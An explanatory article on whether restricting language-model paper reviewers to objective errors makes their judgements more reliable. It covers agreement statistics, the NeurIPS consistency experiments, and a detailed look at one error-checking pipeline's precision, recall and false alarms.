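# Keeping automated paper reviewers to objective errors: does it make their judgements more reliable?

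## What automated reviewers are asked to judge, and what makes a judgement reliable

In peer review, researchers read a paper before a journal or conference publishes it, point out its faults and advise whether to accept it. An automated reviewer is a language model, or a pipeline of several, that reads a paper and produces criticisms, scores or both. Conferences have started to try them because submissions are growing faster than the number of qualified human reviewers. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

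Some designers restrict an automated reviewer to objective errors, which are mistakes a reader can demonstrate, such as a wrong derivative or a table that contradicts the text. They leave out subjective criteria, such as novelty and importance, on which informed experts can disagree without anyone being wrong. Whether this restriction makes the reviewer more reliable depends on what it would otherwise judge and on what "reliable" means.

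### The reviewer's task

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, has a fairly typical review form. According to its *Main Track Handbook*, a reviewer summarises the paper, discusses its strengths and weaknesses, and separately grades its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. The reviewer then gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence rating from 1 to 5.

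In NeurIPS's *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026), quality covers whether the paper is technically sound, whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors used their methods appropriately. Correctness and experimental design therefore share a single grade, although a wrong sign in an equation and a doubtful choice of comparison system are different kinds of fault. Clarity covers the writing and organisation. Significance concerns whether other people are likely to use or build on the results, and originality concerns new insight and a clear difference from earlier work. The criteria vary with the type of paper. For a theory paper, the correctness of the claims comes first, and reviewers should not mark the paper down for having no experiments.

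The overall score combines all of this into one number. A 5, for instance, requires a technically solid paper with high potential value in at least one area of AI. Two reviewers who agree on every fault in a paper can still give it different scores because they weigh the faults differently.

A language model reviewer receives the text of the paper and a prompt, which is a set of written instructions. The prompt may list the conference's criteria, and it may include an exclusion instruction, which tells the model what not to comment on. A single prompt is the simplest arrangement, but Biswas and colleagues found that just asking an off-the-shelf model for a review gave poor results. For AAAI's 2026 meeting, they built a longer pipeline and ran it on all 22,977 papers that reached full review.

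Biswas and colleagues' software first converted each PDF to text with marked-up formulas and tables, and the model received both versions. The model then worked through five prompts, on the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, with access to the results of earlier stages. It could run Python code to check calculations and search the web for related work. After drafting a review, it checked the draft for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper, then revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. The reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. In a survey afterwards, some participants complained that the system had misread equations and tables, which can lead to false criticisms even when the model reasons well.

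### Precision, recall, consistency and validity

A flag is one problem that an automated reviewer reports, before anyone has checked it. Precision is the share of flags that are real mistakes. If a reviewer raises ten flags and eight are real mistakes, its precision is 80%. Recall is the share of the real mistakes in a paper that the reviewer flags. If the same paper contains twenty mistakes, those eight flags give a recall of 40%. A reviewer that reports only the most blatant error can have perfect precision but almost no recall. Recall is much harder to measure than precision because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a real paper.

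Consistency is how closely a reviewer's judgements agree when it is run repeatedly on the same paper. A reviewer that scores a paper 5 on one run and 2 on the next is inconsistent. Validity is how well a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. An "importance" score that tracks how confident a paper's wording is lacks validity, even if the score is the same on every run.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) connects consistency and validity to two kinds of error. Random error scatters repeated measurements and makes them less consistent, while systematic error pushes them all the same way and makes them less valid. Measurement theorists use "reliability" to mean only consistency, which is narrower than the everyday sense, but someone deciding whether to trust a reviewer needs its judgements to be both consistent and valid.

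A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes two hypothetical committees that accept papers based on their number of references. The committees would always agree, but their decisions would be worthless.

Language models can behave in much this way. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models choose the better of two answers on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. When they sampled the same Qwen3 model several times, its errors had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972, where 1 would mean that it failed on exactly the same items every time. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time on a single vote and 48.2% on a majority of five votes, both below the 50% expected from guessing. These are small models, the task was not paper review, and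 the errors of the MiniMax models in the same study were less correlated (0.664 to 0.706). Still, the experiment shows why getting the same flag from five runs of one reviewer is weak evidence that the flag is right.

A judge's consistency also depends on what the tester holds fixed. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped only the order of the two answers.

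### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement between two judges can look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers go through the equations in a paper and each answers "correct" 90% of the time, completely at random. They will agree on 82% of the equations (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read any of them. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

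A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different chance term. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of "yes" answers from the two reviewers, and p₊ the average of the two. Then:

- chance agreement in Cohen's kappa = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)
- chance agreement in Gwet's AC1 = 2p₊(1 − p₊)

Cohen's term is the agreement that would result if both reviewers guessed on every item at their usual rates. Gwet instead assumed what *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* describes as "occasional guessing", where reviewers get the easy cases right and choose between two answers at random on the hard ones. If a share r of the cases is hard, reviewers agree by luck on about r/2 of all cases. Because r isn't observed directly, Gwet estimates it from how evenly the answers split,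 but according to the same article this estimate is biased.

An invented example shows how far apart the two statistics can be. Reviewers A and B each say whether 100 equations are correct:

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: no | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 equations, so observed agreement is 0.90. Cohen's chance term is 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Gwet's chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

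Kappa is low because nearly all the answers are "yes", which raises chance agreement to 0.82. Agreement can then exceed chance by at most 0.18, and the ten disagreements remove more than half of that. If the reviewers had split their answers evenly between "yes" and "no", with 45 equations in each agreeing cell and 5 in each of the others, they would still agree on 90. Chance agreement would then be 0.50 under either method, and both kappa and AC1 would be 0.80.

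Statisticians often call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) discusses it using three evaluators' judgements of the quality of 57 clinical trials, and favours AC1. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of their diagnoses of one personality disorder, but the lowest kappa was 0.565 and the lowest AC1 was 0.757.

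For error-finding, though, the low kappa is informative. In the invented table, at least one reviewer objected to 15 equations, but both objected to only 5 of them. If A is replaced with a reviewer that answers "yes" to everything, observed agreement with B stays at 0.90 and kappa falls to 0, while AC1 rises slightly, to 0.89. By AC1, a reviewer that never finds a mistake would look marginally better than one that finds some. Anyone reporting agreement on rare errors should therefore include the table alongside whichever coefficient they choose. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also points out that the usual labels for kappa, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60, don't carry over to AC1.

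### How far human reviewers agree

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of their submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the second and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The table combines the counts from both experiments, and its last two rows apply the formulas above to those counts.

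| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues report that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). This is compatible with the committees agreeing on roughly three papers in four, because most papers were rejected by both. Committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on 35.1% of them, so the reviewers did clearly better than chance. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it is based on few accepted papers.

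*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using public scores from ICLR, another machine learning conference. It simulated second committees for 2017 to 2025 and estimated that 20% to 25% of decisions would change. The estimate may be too low, because when the simulation was checked against the 2021 experiment at four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9%, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors had not withdrawn.

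To find the source of the disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of three parts: a quality that all reviewers of the paper perceive (estimated variance 1.28), an offset for the reviewer's generosity (0.24), and a remainder specific to that reviewer and that paper (1.27). After correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers did not share.

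They call this half subjective, but taste probably doesn't explain all of it. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. In other cases the committees differed over the value of the work, and in others one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Missing an objective error like this adds to the inconsistency, just as a difference of taste does.

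Disagreement among human reviewers limits how well their scores can serve as a standard for a machine. A machine that exactly reproduced one 2021 committee's decisions would still have disagreed with the other committee on 23% of papers. In Cortes and Lawrence's fitted model, a machine that perfectly recovered the shared quality of every paper would correlate at only about 0.71 (the square root of one half) with a single reviewer's corrected score. A moderate match with human scores may therefore be close to the best possible.

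Close agreement with human reviewers would not establish that an automated reviewer's judgements are valid either. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that such agreement proves little where the human judgements may themselves be unsound, and there is some reason to doubt human review scores. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between review scores and later citations among papers accepted in 2014 (0.05), and a weak one among the rejected papers they could trace (0.22). Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, but they are independent of the reviewers.

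One way round the problem is to check each criticism instead of comparing verdicts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate the correctness, significance and sufficiency of evidence of 2,960 criticisms from human and automated reviews of 82 papers. Correctness is the easiest of the three to settle without relying on opinion, since whether a derivation follows does not depend on who reads it. Some journals already limit human reviewers in a similar way. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention PLOS One, whose reviewers judge papers on technical correctness and not on perceived importance.

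The proposal is to tell an automated reviewer to report only objective errors and not to comment on experimental design choices, writing quality or novelty. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave their Paper Correctness Checker these instructions in *To Err Is Human*. The proposal involves two claims that need separate evidence: that language models judge objective questions more reliably than subjective ones, and that telling a model to keep to objective questions makes its judgements more reliable.

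## A checker told to report only objective mistakes

In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues used their Paper Correctness Checker to estimate how many mistakes published AI papers contain. They limited it to objective errors so that people could verify its reports consistently. A count of debatable complaints across thousands of papers would not mean much. This reason is about measurement and would hold even if the model were no better at finding objective errors than at judging novelty.

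### The pipeline

The checker has four modules, which run in this order:

1. A detector reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as mathematical errors, contradictions and miscalculations. It uses GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at "medium reasoning effort", a setting that controls how long the model works on a problem before answering.
2. A verifier, also GPT-5 at medium effort, goes over each listed mistake and removes false alarms. It marks some of the remaining ones as potentially substantive.
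3. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, takes the PDF and one flag at a time and assigns the flag to one of four categories.
4. GPT-5 proposes a correction, or returns "No immediate fix" if the problem has no safe local repair.

A substantive mistake could change some of the paper's results, alter how readers interpret them, or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. An invalid proof counts as substantive, but a wrong cross-reference doesn't, nor does a formula typo that doesn't affect the main results.

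The detector and the verifier are both instructed to exclude issues of experimental design, writing quality and novelty. Bianchi and colleagues also exclude importance, clarity, grammar and ordinary typos from the scope of their study, but they don't say whether the prompts mention these.

The paper doesn't include the prompts either. The code is public in *Reviewing Agents*, a repository owned by Together AI, where three of the five authors work. Its front page names the two reviewing modules and shows how to run them but does not include their prompts. A designer who wants to copy the exclusion instruction therefore has only a description of it.

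In the example code on that page, the verifier receives the PDF along with the detector's list of issues, the detector's reasoning and a score. It starts from the detector's argument, so it is not an independent second reading, and it runs on the same model. Yang and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model tend to fail on the same items, which suggests that the verifier will miss some of the detector's misunderstandings. Bianchi and colleagues do not report how many flags the verifier removed or how many of those removals were right.

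The table lists the four categories, an example of each from the checked papers, and each category's share of all flags in the main study.

| Category | Example | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Table or figure | The text gives 500 optimisation steps per starting point, but a table gives 1,000 | 9.3% |
| Mathematics or formula | An appendix gives the wrong derivative of a loss function | 54.0% |
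| Cross-reference | A paragraph discusses the panels of Figure 7, but those panels are in Figure 2 | 5.3% |
| Text | A footnote defines an "unbiased" estimator as one that converges to the true value as the sample grows, which is the definition of a consistent estimator | 31.4% |

The categories record where a mistake appears, whatever its cause. If a mistake fits more than one category, the classifier uses the one nearest the top of the table. "Mathematics" therefore covers everything from a typo in an equation to a failed proof. The text category includes "logically imprecise" explanations, which is close to the writing quality the models are supposed to ignore.

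Some text mistakes also can't be verified from the paper alone. One ICLR 2018 paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs. The checker flagged this as an error and gave the correct size as about 0.3 million, which the human reviewer confirmed. The checker had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from GPT-5's training data.

### Working through the flags

An ICLR 2021 paper on federated learning, a way of training one model across many devices without pooling their data, used the logistic loss:

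ℓ = log(1 + e^(−μ))

Its appendix gave the derivative as −μ / (1 + e^μ). The checker flagged this and gave −1 / (1 + e^μ) instead. The chain rule settles the matter:

1. Write u = 1 + e^(−μ), so that ℓ = log u. The derivative of log u with respect to u is 1/u.
2. The derivative of u with respect to μ is −e^(−μ).
3. Multiplying the two gives −e^(−μ) / (1 + e^(−μ)).
4. Multiplying top and bottom by e^μ gives −1 / (e^μ + 1).

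The checker was right, and the published formula has an extra factor of μ. It matches the correct formula only at μ = 1. At μ = 0 the true slope is −0.5, but the published formula gives 0. At μ = −1 the true slope is −0.73, but the published formula gives +0.73, which has the wrong sign. In this loss, μ is usually negative when a classifier gets an example wrong, and training reduces the loss by raising μ. Training with the published formula would instead lower μ further for those examples.

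The checker and the human reviewer both marked this mistake as substantive. It may not have affected the paper's experiments, because machine learning software usually computes derivatives automatically.

The second example comes from a NeurIPS 2023 paper on collaborative filtering, which recommends items to people based on the preferences of many users. The paper argued that two covariance matrices are positive semidefinite and that their product must therefore be positive semidefinite too. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if xᵀMx is never negative, whichever vector x one picks. Covariance matrices always have this property, but a small example shows that their product can lack it. Writing each matrix row by row, take:

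- A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]
- B = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

For x = (x₁, x₂), xᵀAx = x₁² and xᵀBx = (x₁ + x₂)². Neither can be negative, so A and B are both positive semidefinite. Their product, AB = [[1, 1], [0, 0]], fails the definition because it isn't symmetric. It would fail even without the symmetry requirement, because xᵀABx = x₁² + x₁x₂, which is −1 for x = (1, −2).

The paper's claim would be true if the two matrices commuted (AB = BA). The weaker claim that the product's determinant can't be negative is true in every case, because that determinant equals the product of the two matrices' determinants. The checker cited this rule in its explanation. If the paper's argument needs only the determinant, the result may still hold despite the mistake. The checker marked the flag as minor, while the human reviewer thought it substantive.

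Both of these take a few lines to check, but others took Bianchi and colleagues more work. An ICLR 2021 paper on graph neural networks stated a theorem that its method gives different graphs different representations, provided that none of the functions it uses gives the same output for two different inputs. The checker objected to one step of the proof, which assumed that equal representations must come from the same nodes, but it did not show that the theorem was false.

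The human reviewer constructed a counterexample with two graphs. One has two unconnected nodes with the values 0 and 2, which the network updates to 1 and 3. The other has two unconnected nodes with the values 1 and 3, which the network updates to 0 and 2. The final representation pools the original and updated values without recording which are which, so both graphs end up with the same pool of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The checker was right to flag the problem but understated it, and it took an expert to find out how serious it was. In an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, one invalid step that the checker flagged undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

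### Results for 2,500 papers

Bianchi and colleagues then ran the checker on a random sample of 2,500 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). They left out PDFs larger than 10 megabytes and older NeurIPS papers, partly to avoid errors in converting the files to text. The checker costs less than $0.50 per paper.

| | ICLR | NeurIPS | TMLR |
|---|---|---|---|
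| Papers | 1,600 | 500 | 400 |
| Flags per paper | 4.49 | 4.68 | 5.28 |
| Flags per paper, earliest period | 4.1 (2018) | 3.8 (2021) | 5.0 (2022–23) |
| Flags per paper, 2025 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Papers with a potentially substantive flag | 23.8% | 30.8% | 36.0% |

The checker averaged 4.66 flags per paper across all three venues, with a standard error of 0.04. It flagged at least one mistake in 2,481 papers, or 99.2%.

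Bianchi and colleagues often call these numbers counts of mistakes, but for nearly all of the papers nobody has checked the flags. A Chinese news article, 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026), lost this distinction in its headline, which stated that 99.2% of top publications have problems, although its text reported that the checker had flagged a problem in 99.2% of papers. Because only 19 papers had no flags, the presence of a flag is very weak evidence of whether a paper is better or worse than others.

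The number of flags rose over time at all three venues, most steeply at NeurIPS, where it went up by 55%. Part of the NeurIPS rise could come from longer files, because the conference only began requiring appendices in the main PDF in 2024. Bianchi and colleagues reran the checker on just the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper and told the model not to penalise papers for missing appendices or cut-off references. The average number of flags still rose, as did the share of papers with a potentially substantive flag.

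This rules out appendix length as the whole explanation for the rise in flags. Newer papers may fit more equations into ten pages, which would give equally careful authors more chances to make mistakes. The checker's precision may also differ between older and newer papers, and the study reports precision only for one sample pooled across years. Flags clearly increased, but how much of the increase reflects a rise in real mistakes is less certain.

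### How the authors validated the checker

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 papers from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. The checker had raised 316 flags in these papers. The researchers divided the papers among themselves at random and judged whether each flag was a real mistake. They confirmed 263, which gives a precision of 83.2%. They also judged the category of each mistake and found the classifier's labels 84% accurate.

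The 83.2% precision applies only to papers with a potentially substantive flag, because only those could enter the sample. Going by the shares in the table above, they make up about 27% of the 2,500 papers. Precision on the other 73% was not measured. It could be lower if papers with one serious flag tend to have more real mistakes of other kinds, or higher if papers with difficult proofs also produce more false alarms.

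The people who built the checker also confirmed its flags. They had the expertise to do so, as the graph counterexample shows, and whether a derivative is wrong doesn't depend on who checks it. But they knew the checker had flagged every item they looked at, so they could have been generous in borderline cases, especially in the text category. The study doesn't report how often two annotators agreed that the same flag was a real mistake. Outside experts judging a mix of flagged and unflagged passages would have provided stronger evidence.

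To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues took five papers they had co-written and made three altered copies of each, with six injected errors per copy, for a total of 90 errors across 15 copies. Some errors were simple, such as a miscalculation or a wrong citation, and others required specialist knowledge, such as how to derive an influence function (an estimate of how much one training example affects a model). They ran the checker three times on each copy and averaged the results, ignoring mistakes already in the original papers.

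The checker found 60.0% of the injected errors. Recall was highest for mathematics (66.7%), followed by tables and figures (61.9%), text (55.9%) and cross-references (53.8%). Cross-references came last even though checking them requires no expertise, so how easily a person could confirm an error is a poor guide to how reliably this checker catches it. However, the differences between categories are based on small numbers of errors.

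The authors injected errors into their own papers, so they could be sure that each one really was an error. But all five papers were published between 2021 and 2024, so the original versions may have been in GPT-5's training data, as the size of the dataset in the earlier example evidently was. If so, recall could be lower on a new manuscript. Errors that researchers invent may also be easier or harder to find than the ones they make by accident.

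Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe a larger test of this kind in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They injected 357 errors of three severity levels into 30 recent preprints in astrophysics and machine learning, and compared twelve reviewer systems. They also ran the systems on clean copies of the papers to measure false alarms, which the 90-error test did not do.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that because the checker misses many errors, its counts are a conservative estimate of the number of mistakes in the literature. False alarms inflate the counts, so the estimate is conservative only if the missed mistakes outnumber the false alarms. They would at 60% recall and 83% precision, but both figures come from small samples that don't represent the 2,500 papers.

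### Proposed fixes

The authors also tested whether the checker could correct 240 of the confirmed mistakes. It proposed fixes for 207 and returned "No immediate fix" for the other 33, which mostly involved contradictions that were hard to resolve or passages that needed substantial rewriting. The authors judged 157 of the 207 fixes (75.8%) to be correct and adequate.

The paper's abstract describes this as correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes, but that percentage counts only the mistakes for which the checker proposed a fix. The correct fixes cover about 65% of all 240 mistakes. About one in four proposed fixes was wrong or inadequate, even though the authors had already confirmed that each of these flags was a real mistake. This checker is evidently better at finding errors than at fixing them, and an author who accepted its corrections without checking them would introduce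 new errors.

One of the successful fixes was to a proof in an ICLR 2024 paper on contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing similar and dissimilar examples. The proof was meant to show that a certain quantity is a norm, a measure of size. A norm has to satisfy ‖μM‖ = |μ| ‖M‖ for every number μ, but the proof left out the absolute value, so μ = −2 would give a negative size. The proof also stated that the size of a sum equals the sum of the sizes, when it only has to be less than or equal to it. The checker added the absolute value and changed the equals sign to "≤". With those two changes, the human reviewer found the proof correct.

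### Where the false alarms came from

The authors rejected 53 of the 316 flags. They attribute most of these false alarms to text extraction errors and unusual notation, and some to incomplete reasoning.

In one case, a paper gave an upper bound on the gap between a sample statistic and the true population value. It correctly stated that the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows. The text extraction lost the square root sign, so the model read the rate as 1/n and flagged it. For a sample of 10,000, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001, so the objection was reasonable for the formula the model read.

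Another false alarm came from an algorithm with a layout like this:

```
if the first test passes:
    do P
    if the second test passes:
        do Q
else:
    do R
```

The indentation shows that "else" belongs to the first test, so R happens when the first test fails. The checker attached "else" to the second test instead. On that reading, R happens when the first test passes and the second fails, which would have been a mistake.

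In the notation example, a paper used the letter Z for a vector of probabilities and defined it explicitly, but the checker still claimed that Z was not a probability vector. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that convention misled the checker, because machine learning papers commonly use p for probabilities and z for logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

Better file handling might prevent some of these errors, but it isn't clear how many. The example code in the repository passes the PDF directly to the detector. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, the company's interface sends the model both the text extracted from a PDF and images of its pages. If the checker received the papers this way, GPT-5 had an image showing the square root sign and still relied on the faulty text. Biswas and colleagues also gave their model two versions of each paper, and some participants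 still complained about misread equations.

Bianchi and colleagues found extraction errors relatively easy to recognise from the checker's explanation, so a person with the original PDF can often dismiss the resulting flags quickly. They advise treating every flag as a possible mistake until someone has verified it.

All three false alarms concern questions with definite answers: what rate a bound has, when a statement runs and what a symbol stands for. Telling the model not to judge novelty, writing quality or experimental design would not have prevented any of them.

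### No run without the exclusion instruction

Bianchi and colleagues report no comparison run without the exclusion instruction. The 83.2% precision is for the whole system, including GPT-5, the request for objective mistakes, the exclusion instruction and the verifier, so the instruction's own effect is unknown. It might have added nothing, if the request for objective mistakes was enough to keep the model from commenting on other matters. It might also have removed many weak flags, or discouraged the model from reporting real errors that looked like matters of experimental design. Bianchi and colleagues also don't report how often the model commented on excluded matters despite the instruction.

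The same repository contains reviewers with a much wider task, but they can't serve as the missing comparison. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 253 papers, written mainly by AI systems, for soundness, significance, clarity and originality. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30 and Gemini's 4.23. The average pairwise correlation between the models' scores was 0.48. That correlation measures how much different models agree about whole papers, while the checker's 83.2% is the share of one system's flags that people confirmed, on a different set of papers.

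## Deciding which questions the model may answer

Without an experiment comparing restricted and unrestricted automated reviewers, the case for restriction rests on four arguments about the questions themselves. Objective questions have right answers, so a designer can grade the model's answers. A flag about an objective error points to a place in the paper, where a person or a second model can check it. Answering objective questions takes little knowledge of a field's customs. Experts also agree more on these questions, so a validation study can show whether the model succeeds. Each argument has some force, but none justifies excluding all questions about experimental design, novelty or writing quality.

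### Early tests and proposals

Researchers had tried giving a model only part of a reviewer's job before Bianchi and colleagues built their checker. In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on three tasks, which were finding errors, verifying checklists and choosing the better of two papers. In a pilot, they had found that asking the model a specific question produced more useful answers than asking it to write a review.

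The error task used 13 short computer science papers, each with one deliberate error, and GPT-4 found the error in 7. It gave three responses to each of three prompts, and a paper counted as a success if any of the nine responses identified the error. The six papers it failed on didn't include a full proof of the false claim, so finding the error took outside knowledge. One of them falsely stated that the problem of assigning reviewers to papers violates a condition that would make it easy to solve. GPT-4 accepted the statement, although earlier research had shown that the problem satisfies the condition.

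The checklist task used questions that NeurIPS authors answer about their own papers, such as whether they cite the creators of the data they use. GPT-4 received the relevant sections of 15 papers and answered correctly in 86.6% of 119 cases. However, Liu and Shah used only items to which the authors had answered "yes", and 86.6% of those answers were right, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored the same.

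GPT-4 contradicted 12 of the authors' 16 wrong answers and 9 of their 103 right ones. Eight of those nine false objections arose because the text it received didn't contain the evidence, which might have been in a figure, for example.

For the last task, Liu and Shah wrote ten pairs of abstracts in which one abstract clearly had the stronger results. GPT-4 failed on six pairs, but one wrong response out of three counted as a failure, a much stricter rule than the one for the error task. Of its 30 responses, 17 were right, compared with about 15 expected from guessing.

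Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, cite this result to support their view that models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters. But the abstract pairs had right answers too. In one pair, both abstracts described the same method of storing data across several machines. One version worked whenever d ≥ 2k − 2 and the other whenever d ≥ 2k − 1, so the first covered every case of the second and one more. GPT-4 chose the second every time. The second abstract had stressed how general its method was, and one of GPT-4's responses credited it with the broader scope. Here GPT-4 failed to compare two inequalities correctly, so the test doesn't show that subjective questions are harder. The test was also small and used a 2023 model.

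Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, proposed using models as "manuscript quality checkers" instead of having them write full reviews. They were concerned that automated full reviews would encourage irresponsible use and invite authors to manipulate the model. A checker would do one necessary part of the reviewing and leave people more time to assess completeness, coherence, novelty and significance.

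Their checker looks for critical problems that could invalidate a paper's conclusions. To test it, they collected 1,225 withdrawn papers whose authors had explained what was wrong. They left out problems that a reader was unlikely to spot from the manuscript alone, such as a bug in the code or unreliable raw data. They kept flawed experimental designs, which are in the same category of withdrawals as faulty proofs and analyses.

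Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Responsibly Adopt LLMs in the Peer Review Process?*, also leave novelty and significance to people, but they would give the model work beyond the manuscript. It would run the authors' code, try to rebuild the method from the paper's description, open cited works to see whether they support the claims, and flag papers for ethics review. These proposals assign checking to a model and judgements of importance to people, but they differ on what counts as checking.

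### A right answer to mark against

If a question has a right answer, a designer can count how often the model gets it right, as Bianchi and colleagues did, and can use those results to improve the model.

In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) limited their model to soundness, meaning whether accurate and convincing evidence supports a paper's claims, because they consider it the most important and most objective of the standard reviewing criteria. They trained a small model of about 4 billion parameters by rewarding criticisms that rested on correct premises, raised a serious doubt about a main claim, and covered known problems. Its precision rose from 11.3% to 47.4% and its recall from 29.6% to 51.4%. Without the reward for correct premises, precision was only 13.1%.

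Precision is measured more strictly here than elsewhere, because a true but minor criticism counts against it. Another language model, GPT-5.4, did the grading, but PaperCritic still outscored two leading models when Ryu and colleagues switched to a different grader.

The same experiment shows that a model won't necessarily find the right answer just because a question has one. Five much larger models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the same soundness task without the special training, and their precision was between 24% and 36%. Keeping to soundness isn't enough to make human reviewers accurate either. Ryu and colleagues collected 23,215 criticisms of soundness, 62% of them from human reviews, and their grader could not confirm the premises of 45% of the total. Questions with right answers do make it possible to measure and train a reviewer.

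### A place in the paper to check

Bianchi and colleagues' checker attaches a location to each flag, such as "Corollary 5" or a page and equation number, so a person can find the passage and check it. Zhang and Abernethy suggest adding a second model pass to verify the problems proposed in the first.

A second pass helps less when both passes use the same faulty text, as may have happened with the lost square root sign. Some real faults also have no location. To confirm that a control experiment is missing, for example, a person has to search the whole paper and its appendices.

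Giving a location also doesn't make a criticism objective. A reviewer can quote a sentence and give its page number, but that doesn't settle whether the sentence is clumsy. A criticism about novelty, though, can come with checkable evidence. The system in *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a paper with earlier work and quotes the passages it relies on. Software then checks that the quoted words appear in the source texts, which catches invented quotations but not unfair comparisons.

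The argument from location therefore supports requiring evidence for every flag, whatever its topic. Kim and colleagues' reviewer prompt roughly follows this principle. It allows criticism of methodology but requires factual correctness and warns that domain experts will check the claims.

### Knowledge of a field's customs

A reviewer needs to know what finance researchers care about to judge whether a finance paper is important, but not to check its algebra. To test how far a model's scores agree with a field's decisions, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o score papers from 2024 finance conferences, then recorded which ones appeared in the top three finance journals within two years. The model's scores for correctness and exposition (clear writing) predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Giving the model a published guide for referees, which stresses importance,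 didn't help.

Only about 18 of the 276 papers in the main analysis (6.5%) reached those journals, so the study could easily have missed a weak signal in the originality and significance scores. Publication also depends on editors, who may be wrong about importance. Still, the split recurred in 41 accounting papers and with GPT-5. It resembles the survey responses Biswas and colleagues received about the AAAI pilot, in which participants valued the technical flags and complained most often about novelty and significance.

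However, Lu and colleagues split the questions differently from Bianchi and colleagues. The two informative scores in Lu and colleagues' study were correctness, which covers whether the empirical design is convincing, and exposition, which covers writing quality. Bianchi and colleagues told their models to ignore three topics, including these two.

Answering objective questions also takes more background knowledge than the argument implies. The checker could correct the size of a dataset only because GPT-5 already had the correct figure, and GPT-4's failures on short papers came from missing or unused knowledge. Familiarity with a field's customs can also cause errors, as in the checker's false alarm about the letter Z. A model answering objective questions can mostly do without knowledge of what a field values, but it may still need knowledge of the field's facts and notation.

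### Agreement among experts

Noise in expert ratings limits how closely any model can match them, as the NeurIPS scores showed. Charles Spearman's attenuation formula, from 1904, shows by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

In the narrow sense used in measurement theory, a judge's reliability is the share of the variation in the judge's ratings that isn't random error. If two equally reliable experts measure the same thing, the correlation between their ratings equals the reliability of each. Since a true correlation can't exceed 1, the highest correlation we can expect to observe between two judges with reliabilities R₁ and R₂ is √(R₁ × R₂).

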